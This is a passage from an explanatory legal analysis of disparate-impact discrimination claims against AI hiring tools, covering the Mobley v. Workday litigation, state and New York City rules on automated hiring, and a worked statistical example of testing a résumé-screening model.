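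Mobley proposed a collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform and been "denied employment recommendations". According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, that its customers decide whether to use the AI features, and that applicants differ too much in their qualifications and in the jobs they sought.

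Lin answered that some of the tools grade applicants, which could amount to recommending them. The collective already excluded people who applied to employers that did not use the features. She thought the applicants, despite their differences, shared the most important question, which was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on people over 40. They could use common evidence to answer it, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the results. Seyfarth thought the order never properly defined the "AI recommendation system" that it treated as a single policy.

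That criticism matters more at the second step, because combining employers can create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose that two employers use the same software, with these results:

| Employer | Under 40: advanced | 40 and over: advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Insurance company | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
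| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

The software advances older and younger applicants at the same rate at each employer. The combined ratio is low only because most of the older applicants applied for jobs that were harder to get. A sound study would therefore compare people who applied for the same job, then average the differences across jobs. If older applicants did worse in most of those comparisons, Workday's point about varied employers would be much weaker.

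In July 2025 Lin added applicants screened by the HiredScore features. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she left that argument for the second step, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes Workday as telling the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software during the relevant period, so the collective might have "hundreds of millions" of members. But one person can send many applications, and Mobley alone sent more than 100. The total also presumably includes applicants under 40 and applications to employers that never switched on the features. People had until March 7, 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 have done so, which is fewer than one in 10,000 if hundreds of millions were eligible.

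### A reasonable factor other than age

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over. It gives employers a defense that Title VII lacks, which allows them to act on a "reasonable factor other than age" even if doing so hurts older workers more than younger ones.

The Supreme Court applied this defense in *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the 2005 case that recognized disparate-impact claims under the statute. Jackson, Mississippi had given proportionately larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, and most officers over 40 had served longer. The city wanted its junior officers' pay to match what nearby departments offered. The Court found this reasonable and ruled against the older officers. It did not matter that the city might have reached its goal in some other way. The Court also held that the stricter rules of *Wards Cove* still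 apply to age claims, because Congress amended only Title VII when it overrode those rules in 1991.

Three years later, *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* held that the employer has the burden of persuasion on the reasonableness defense, though it does not have to show business necessity. The laboratory had to cut jobs, so managers scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and added points for years of service. Of the 31 salaried people it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old.

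Workday could argue that matching an applicant's skills to a job is reasonable, which would be a strong defense if the software does nothing else. But if a model has learned to favor recent graduates because recruiters used to pick them, its owner would have to identify a factor other than age behind that preference and persuade the court that using it was reasonable. That could be difficult if nobody can explain how the model scores applicants.

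### Whether applicants can bring these claims

Workday also argues that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. The relevant paragraph forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities or harm that person's "status as an employee". Title VII had nearly the same wording until Congress added applicants to it in 1972, but Congress never made that change to the age statute.

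Two federal appeals courts, each sitting with all its active judges, have accepted this argument. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), a 49-year-old had applied for a sales job that the company wanted to fill with people two or three years out of college. The Eleventh Circuit held that only employees could claim disparate impact. The Seventh Circuit agreed in *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), where a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job that allowed no more than seven years' experience.

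On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled the other way, following *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), a decision of her own court. Workday argued that *Rabin* had depended on deference to the EEOC, which *Loper Bright* no longer allows. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin replied that it had not, and that a court may still find an agency's longstanding view persuasive. Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute did not persuade her either, because the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments.

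Workday has a serious textual argument. "His employees" does not naturally include job applicants, and the 1972 change to Title VII suggests that Congress knew how to add them. But a Senate report said at the time that the change only stated what the law already was. Workday's reading would also have the odd result that a 50-year-old clerk could challenge a test her employer uses for promotions, while a 50-year-old outsider who failed the same test for the same job could not.

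Workday asked to appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. Lin refused because an early appeal would not bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday can raise the question again after a final judgment, so the 15,000 people in the collective could win at trial and then lose on this point on appeal. The race and sex claims do not face the same risk because Title VII mentions applicants. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion did not address age claims.

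### Claims under California law

In late 2025 three women, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, asked to join Mobley as named plaintiffs. They added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin dismissed the California claims in March 2026 because the complaint did not connect them to the state, but she let the plaintiffs revise it.

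Lin allowed the revised claims on June 22. The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs, maintains and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. She held that this was enough, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because a state that regulates conduct within its borders is not applying its law outside them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she also refused to make Workday's liability depend on whether its customers were liable. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities.

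At a hearing a week earlier, Lin had called Workday's position "odd". Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* quotes her as saying that the position would apparently subject the company to the laws of "all 50 states and countries around the world". One state's law may be less of a burden for a vendor with customers everywhere.

The June ruling also let Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, continue her disability claim. She alleges that the tools can treat medical leave and similar gaps in employment as signs of poor health. Lin dismissed Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

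### Privileged tests and other companies' records

To calculate an impact ratio, the plaintiffs need to know who applied for each job, whether a challenged feature was on, what result it gave and which group each applicant belonged to. They have struggled to get this information, partly because their own lawyers delayed. Workday gave them a list of customers in October 2025, but by January 2026 the lawyers had not subpoenaed any of those customers or any other outside company. Lin wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

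On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs the data from its internal bias tests. She held that the data was protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications made for legal advice confidential. Workday had told her that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. A company "AI Fact Sheet" mentioned the testing, but Beeler held that revealing the tests' existence did not waive the privilege.

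Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. A party has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their data. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out.

The plaintiffs did get some documents about Workday's own workforce, because the company uses the same tools in its own hiring. They include Workday's EEO-1 reports, which count employees by race, sex and type of job. The reports don't record age or show whom the software rejected, so they are a poor substitute for applicant data. The order also covered Workday's documents for the federal office that oversees contractors, which might be more useful if they include counts of applicants.

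In *Wards Cove*, Justice White justified strict proof of causation partly on the ground that plaintiffs had broad access to employers' files. That reasoning is weaker in a suit against a vendor, where the files belong to hundreds of companies that are not defendants. The plaintiffs must subpoena each company separately, and each can object to the cost or to the loss of applicants' privacy.

The privilege ruling lets Workday withhold its tests but not the underlying facts, so the plaintiffs can run their own tests if they obtain the records. Workday also could not normally use favorable results as evidence while keeping the rest secret. But the ruling gives vendors a reason to have lawyers direct their audits. Maatman and his colleagues, who work for a firm that defends employers, advise companies to do that. A vendor could then learn that its model has a large adverse impact without having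 to tell its customers or the people the model screened out.

### Workday's case against a group trial

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. She is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each chooses which features to turn on and how to set them. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Workday has told HR Dive that it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That is a good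 answer to a claim of intentional discrimination but not to a claim of disparate impact.

Workday's most damaging points are about gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence. According to the company, nothing shows that its AI features ever scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. The data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyze age. The plaintiffs might estimate ages from graduation years, but some older applicants leave those off. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

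Workday adds that people who joined the suit describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference Lin drew in 2024 from the fact that Mobley's rejections all came from employers that used Workday, since some of them may never have used the features he blames. But it doesn't show that the features are harmless. Everyone who joined had a reason to complain, so their stories would sound alike even if the software rejected older applicants twice as often. The only way to find out whether the features do harm is to compare selection rates with and without them.

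Workday's argument that its customers use different settings is strong against a single class covering all three features, particularly after *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. It would be weaker against a smaller group, such as people whom Candidate Skills Match graded for similar jobs. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members could generally still sue individually, but few would find that worth the cost.

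### Harper v. Sirius XM

Arshon Harper, a Black job seeker, took the more usual course of suing an employer. He filed *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio* in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025, alleging disparate treatment and disparate impact. He says the company used software from the vendor iCIMS to reject him for about 150 jobs, and that the software relied on information correlated with race, such as schools and zip codes.

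Harper does not have to show that Sirius XM was anyone's agent, because it was the employer offering the jobs. The company probably also controls its own applicant records, and it can't argue that hundreds of other companies made the decisions. But one person's rejections, whether Harper's or Mobley's, do not show how Black applicants fared as a group. An order in Harper's favor would also bind only Sirius XM, so other employers could keep using the same software.

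## State and city rules on automated hiring

California, New Jersey and Illinois have applied their existing civil rights laws, including the ban on unjustified disparate impact, to hiring software. New York City requires a yearly statistical audit of automated hiring tools, and Colorado will require notices and human review from January 2027. These rules remain in place despite the federal retreat from disparate impact enforcement, because states and cities enforce their own laws.

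### California: testing as evidence

California's rules took effect on October 1, 2025 and interpret the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's counterpart to Title VII. They clarify existing law more than they add to it, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They define an automated decision system as a computational process that makes, or helps a person make, a decision about an employment benefit such as hiring or promotion. The definition covers both a fixed rule that rejects applicants without a forklift license and a language model that grades interviews.

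California's rules forbid employers to use a system or selection criteria that discriminate against "an applicant or employee or a class of applicants or employees", as quoted in CalChamber's *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems*. They also treat an employer's agents, including companies that recruit or screen applicants for it, as employers. Ward (2025), in *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*, traces this definition to *Raines*, the decision Judge Lin used against Workday.

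California's AI employment regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence for a claim or a defense. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, says the rules "require anti-bias testing", which is too strong.

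If a hospital tested its screening software, found an impact ratio of 0.65 for Black applicants, and kept using the software, the results would help a rejected applicant's case. If the hospital instead switched to an equally accurate version with a ratio of 0.85, its testing would help its defense, though it might still have to show that the software was job-related. An applicant could then propose an alternative. Under California's older regulations, that alternative must serve the employer's purpose equally well.

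It is unclear how this rule applies to a company that tests its software but keeps the results privileged, as Workday did. The company could not use the results in its defense, but California's evidence code generally bars courts from drawing conclusions from a claim of privilege. The applicant might therefore be unable to argue from the company's silence that it had not tested its software.

Employers must also keep their systems' data, including applicants' information and the outcomes, for at least four years, according to Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025). This duty would remain if the EEOC carried out its plan to stop requiring records of adverse impact, so applicants in California should still be able to get the numbers they need.

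Separate rules under the state's privacy law start on January 1, 2027. They cover businesses with more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, and some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. These businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business is exempt from this requirement if it uses the system solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exemption gives employers a reason to validate their software. But the rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment, so an employer can avoid them by having a trained person review each result, with authority to change it.

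### New Jersey: an alternative need not be equally effective

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in force since December 15, 2025, use the same three steps and burdens for employment claims as Title VII. Each side needs empirical evidence, such as selection rates. Personal accounts can support the statistics but can't replace them, so one applicant's more than 100 rejections, like Mobley's, would not prove a case on their own.

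The Division originally proposed requiring a less discriminatory alternative to be "equally effective". The ACLU of New Jersey objected that employers could then reject anything slightly more burdensome, such as assessing people individually. The Division agreed and removed the phrase. An alternative must still achieve the employer's legitimate purpose, but it can cost somewhat more or take longer. The parcel company's applicant might therefore win in New Jersey with the costlier trial shift, which would fail under the Justice Department's 2026 standard.

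The US Chamber of Commerce and two New Jersey business groups warned that this change would push employers to balance their hiring by race. They also argued that the Division had no authority to write such rules, because the state's Law Against Discrimination does not mention disparate impact. The Division answered that New Jersey's Supreme Court had recognized disparate impact claims in 2005. That is a good answer on whether the claims exist, but it doesn't settle how strong an alternative must be. On that issue the Division had weaker support, an appeals ruling about housing tax credits in which the court described the test without the words "equally effective".

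An employer that buys software must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that it complies with the law. The Division's draft rules included an example in which an employer that had checked a vendor's algorithm beforehand might escape liability, but the final rules omit that example. According to *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026), the Division's March 2026 guidance makes employers responsible for vendors' tools no matter who developed them.

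Software that screens applicants by whether they can work Monday through Saturday may exclude people who observe a Saturday Sabbath, a problem that comparing applicants by race or sex would miss. The rules also require tools that screen by schedule in this way to include a way to request an accommodation.

The Division's rules incorporate the federal Uniform Guidelines by reference. If the EEOC rescinds its version, courts may have to decide whether New Jersey adopted the 1978 text permanently or only for as long as it remained federal policy.

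### Illinois: discriminatory effects and zip codes

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use artificial intelligence in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions if it "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to give notice when they use AI for these decisions.

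Like *Griggs*, the amendment focuses on effects, but it does not mention job-relatedness or alternatives. An employer would probably argue that courts should read the usual business-necessity defense into it. It is also unclear whether using zip codes "as a proxy" requires a racial purpose or only a correlation with race. For example, a warehouse might use zip codes to estimate commuting time, without considering race, and still reject most applicants from Black neighborhoods.

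The amendment protects "employees", a word that has made it harder for older job applicants to bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute. But it expressly covers recruitment and hiring, which would make little sense if applicants had no protection.

### New York City: a yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

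If a tool selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates, as in *Teal*. The auditor compares the sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of these, such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample.

The median score can be far from the cutoff an employer uses. For example, a hypothetical employer interviews only people who score 90 or more.

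| | White applicants | Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by the tool | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Above the median score | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Score of 90 or more | 150 (15%) | 60 (6%) | 0.40 |

The published ratio would be 0.67, although the employer's own cut-off produces a ratio of 0.40. With a very low cut-off, the published ratio would usually be lower than the ratio the cut-off produces. An audit can also combine several employers' data, which can create or hide disparities, as in the example of the warehouse and the insurance company.

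The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the scores predict anything. Random scores would produce ratios close to 1 in a large sample, even though they would be useless for hiring. The auditor also doesn't look for alternatives or measure effects on older or disabled applicants, so an audit would provide no evidence on the age claim against Workday.

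### Few audits and weak enforcement

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required disclosures and found that only 18 had posted an audit and only 13 had posted a notice to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score that counts no more than any other factor can fall outside the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how much weight the employer gives the score.

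Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Most tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but employers with low ratios also have more reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Metaxa and colleagues (2025), whose team included a researcher from the ACLU, searched more widely and found 116 public audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. They struggled to find the documents and to extract comparable numbers from them.

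The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). No court has confirmed these potential violations, but such a large gap suggests the city's reviewers missed many.

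Complaints were unlikely to fill the gap. The HR website Employsome reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about these tools were misrouted. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, as the Comptroller's summary notes (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but better reviews of public websites would still miss an employer that discloses nothing.

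### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. Its AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact, and to assess their systems' effects. The state postponed it until June 30, 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27.

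Colorado's AI Act never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

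Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer must tell applicants if software will materially influence a hiring decision. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant can then ask for the information needed to correct false data, such as a record of two years' experience instead of twelve, but can't demand correction of a score, such as 4 out of 10 for "fit".

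She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence, have the power to change the result, and not simply default to the software's output. This is a much better safeguard than having a recruiter approve a ranked list. But employers have to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that has rejected 50,000 applicants may say that it can't reasonably review them all.

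The act also addresses vendor liability, the issue disputed in *Mobley*. Both vendors and employers can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws, and courts must divide fault between them. A vendor is liable only if the customer used its product as intended and the product materially influenced the decision. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. An applicant might therefore not need to prove that the vendor was the employer's agent, although a vendor could argue that the act only divides liability that already exists.

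Only the state attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so before taking action. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and complying with the act is no defense.

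The attorney general published draft rules in October. He said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. His concern about timing is reasonable, since the final rules were due only shortly before the law takes effect. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations wanted stronger rules.

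### What the rules cover

| Rule | In force | Adverse impact | Job-relatedness | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | Applicant must prove it | Employer's defense | Must serve the purpose equally well |
| New Jersey | December 2025 | Applicant must prove it with empirical evidence | Employer must prove it | Need not be equally effective |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Forbidden if it amounts to discrimination | Not mentioned in the amendment | Not mentioned in the amendment |
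| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Employer must publish ratios for race and sex | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Left to existing law | Left to existing law | Left to existing law |

None of these rules requires an employer to validate hiring software before using it. New York's audit is the only routine measurement they require, and it covers only the first step of a disparate-impact case. Colorado's notices would identify the product that screened an applicant and its maker, but not how other applicants fared. A New York audit could supply some of that information if employers there use the same product, although differences in jobs and settings would limit its value.

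### Federal efforts to displace state laws

President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI laws. Such an order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws but cannot repeal them. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* cites the order as a further source of uncertainty for companies. Although Colorado had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, the administration specifically mentioned the ban when it proposed further action in July 2026, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

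Congress could override these state and city rules, and members have drafted bills that would do so to different degrees. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording probably would not cover rules on how employers use finished models to reject applicants. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress had passed neither by early December.

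Even a broad ban on state AI laws might not stop disparate-impact suits over software. California and New Jersey would still have general civil rights statutes, which cover paper tests as well as models. Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. The constitutional objection in the Justice Department's opinion could be a greater threat, because the Equal Protection Clause binds states directly. If courts accepted that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to hire by race, state disparate-impact laws would be vulnerable too.

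## Testing an automated screening system against the case law

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model to score résumés from 0 to 100 for technician jobs, which involve filling prescriptions under a pharmacist's supervision. The software rejects everyone who scores below 70. In one year, 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B apply (the groups might be white and Black applicants, or men and women). 2,400 people from group A (30%) and 420 from group B (21%) pass. A rejected applicant from group B sues.

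### Measuring the gap

The impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, which is below four-fifths. The plaintiff's expert then uses the two-proportion test to see whether chance could explain the gap. Altogether 2,820 of the 10,000 applicants passed, so the combined pass rate is 0.282:

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √[0.282 × 0.718 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)] = 0.09 / 0.01125 ≈ 8.0

Chance would almost never produce a gap of eight standard deviations. If group B had passed at group A's rate, 180 more of its members would have reached a recruiter. Under *Teal*, the chain can't defend the screening by showing that its recruiters later evened out the hiring.

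The case is harder if the model passes 28.5% of group B. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying gaps that fit the data reasonably well.

| Applicants | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio | z | Plausible gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 21% | 0.70 | 8.0 | 7.0 to 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 28.5% | 0.95 | 1.3 | −0.7 to 3.7 |
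| 100,000 | 30% | 28.5% | 0.95 | 4.2 | 0.8 to 2.2 |

The 1.5-point gap is statistically significant with 100,000 applicants but not with 10,000, although each group B applicant has the same chance of passing in both cases.

Courts disagree about gaps that are small but statistically significant. In the Boston hair-test case, Judge Kayatta accepted a gap of about one percentage point, which was more than seven standard deviations, as enough to show disparate impact, because he knew of no objective way to decide how large a gap must be. He rejected the four-fifths rule as a way to decide, using the example of a police department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones. The department would satisfy the rule because 82% of its Black officers keep their jobs, which is more than four-fifths of the 100% rate for white officers. He also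 expected the later steps of a case to protect employers from trivial complaints, because a plaintiff would struggle to prove that an alternative practice would shrink a tiny gap.

In *Apsley v. Boeing Company* (2012), by contrast, the Tenth Circuit held that older workers had not shown a significant disparate impact, even though the shortfall in their rehiring was more than four and a half standard deviations. When Boeing sold its aircraft plants in Kansas and Oklahoma, the buyer rehired 8,354 of the 10,671 workers. The workers' expert calculated that an age-neutral process would have rehired 7,285 people aged 40 or over. The buyer rehired 7,237, a shortfall of 48. The court called the disparity "very small" in absolute terms, according to LexBlog's *Tenth Circuit raises bar for statistical proof of pattern or practice discrimination* (2012).

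Most of the *Apsley* opinion concerns a separate claim of intentional discrimination. In that part, the judges had doubts about the trial court's reasoning, which stressed that 48 more hires would have removed the problem. They quoted a treatise in which Paetzold and Willborn object that anyone can dismiss a significant result by imagining enough different outcomes.

The confidence interval is more useful than either the ratio or z because it shows how large the gap may be and how uncertain the estimate is. The interval in the table's second row includes zero, so the chain has no clear gap to explain. In the third row, the gap is almost certainly real and affects about 300 people, but it is unlikely to exceed about two points. The First Circuit's rule seems right for a screen that nobody has shown to work. As Kayatta argued, there is little reason to keep a practice that serves no business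 need just because it harms few people. If the screen does pick better technicians, the size of the gap should affect how much the chain must spend on looking for a better screen.

These calculations treat every application as independent. If one person applies for 40 openings with the same résumé, the model will probably reject her 40 times for the same reason, and counting each rejection inflates z. Boston raised a similar objection because many of the same officers took the hair test year after year. The First Circuit set the objection aside because the city had barely developed it. The pharmacy's expert would probably argue this objection more fully, so the plaintiff should count each person once.

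### Choosing the practice to challenge

The plaintiff could challenge the score together with the cut-off of 70, which is the practice measured above. But recruiters may not read every résumé that passes. Suppose they open only the 1,410 with the highest scores, 1,260 from group A and 150 from group B. They then open 15.8% of group A's résumés and 7.5% of group B's, and the impact ratio falls to 0.48. An applicant who scored 74 and never heard back should challenge the ranking together with the limit on how many résumés recruiters open, because the cut-off did not harm her.

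She could also challenge a single feature. If the model lowers scores for gaps in employment, her expert can ask to retrain it without that information. If group B's pass rate then rises to 27% while group A's stays at 30%, the feature accounts for six points of the nine-point gap, and the chain would have to justify using it. If nobody can isolate the features, she can still challenge the score as a whole or rely on the exception for inseparable processes.

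Her choice has consequences later. The Boston officers combined eight years of results because the gap was significant in only three of those years individually. They then argued that the city had to defend each of more than a dozen versions of the test. Kayatta rejected this as unfair because they had relied on treating the test as a single practice when they combined the results.

The same problem arises if the pharmacy's vendor updates its model in July. Suppose half of each group applied before the update, and group A passed at 30% throughout. Group B passed at 15% before July and 27% afterward:

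| Version | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 1,200 of 4,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 9.6 |
| July to December | 1,200 of 4,000 | 270 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.9 |

The yearly ratio of 0.70 combines the results of both versions and doesn't accurately describe either. Someone rejected in March has a stronger case using only the first model's results, while someone rejected in October may have no case without them. The chain should keep a copy of each version with its scores. If it rents a language model that the provider later retires, both sides may be unable to rerun the old screen.

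### Who belongs in the count

Suppose 600 people in group A and 400 in group B had not registered with the state as pharmacy technicians, and all of them failed the screen. If the chain leaves them out of the calculation, the pass rates become 2,400 of 7,400 (32.4%) and 420 of 1,600 (26.3%). The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, though z is still 4.8.

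Leaving unregistered applicants out of the comparison makes sense if the law requires registration before a technician's first day, because *Wards Cove* calls for a comparison of qualified people. It makes less sense if the chain normally hires unregistered people and helps them register. Registration would then be the chain's own requirement, and the plaintiff could challenge its effect. An employer shouldn't be able to improve its ratio by treating everyone its software rejects as unqualified.

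The chain also may not know which group each applicant belongs to, because some people decline to answer questions about race and some employers never ask. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) consider collecting or inferring this information a basic duty of any company that uses such models, with limits on its use for other purposes. Inference usually means guessing from names and addresses, and the mistakes tend to make disparities look smaller. If the chain assigns 10% of each group to the wrong group, regardless of their scores, the apparent pass rates are 29.8% and 23.8%, and the impact ratio appears to be 0.80 when it is 0.70.

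### What the model predicts

The chain now has to show business necessity. Suppose its vendor trained the model on 50,000 old applications, 5,000 of which led to a job, and says that the model predicts the recruiters' decisions with 92% accuracy. That is only two percentage points better than a program that predicts rejection for every applicant, which would be right 90% of the time. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the model reproduces the recruiters' decisions, not that the people it picks fill prescriptions well.

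*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a trucking company that turned away women because of their test results. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had driven trucks successfully before. The EEOC obtained relief for the women in 2021.

To defend its model, the chain needs a study of technicians' work. It should first watch technicians and decide which results matter, such as how many errors they make filling prescriptions. Supervisors' ratings are easier to get but may have the same faults as the ratings at Albemarle's mill. It is also easy to count who stays for a year, but staying may depend on the shifts the manager assigns. Error counts are better if the study compares technicians in similar stores, since a busy store will produce more mistakes.

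The chain should then score new applicants whose records did not help train the model, hide the scores from their future managers, and compare the scores with later errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level, the chain needs about 194 technicians, and for a correlation of 0.10 it needs about 780. A single pharmacy could not run a study this large, but it might instead give applicants a short exercise in reading prescriptions and counting tablets, which could have content validity.

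A study of employees still would not show how people below the cut-off would have done. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) call attention to this problem of "selective labels". It also affects lenders, who never learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid. The chain could reduce the problem by sending recruiters 200 randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off, without their scores. If those it hires make no more errors than hires from above the cut-off, the cut-off is hard to defend. The interview might still screen out people who would have made poor technicians, so this would test how much the model adds to the recruiters' judgment.

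Under Kayatta's reasoning, a screen that rejects some excellent technicians can still pass the second step. He found Boston's hair test job-related even though a state commission had overturned most of the officers' dismissals after finding that a positive result alone did not prove drug use. But the hair test's negative results were undisputed, whereas nobody yet knows how often the résumé model is right.

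### Whether a correlation is enough

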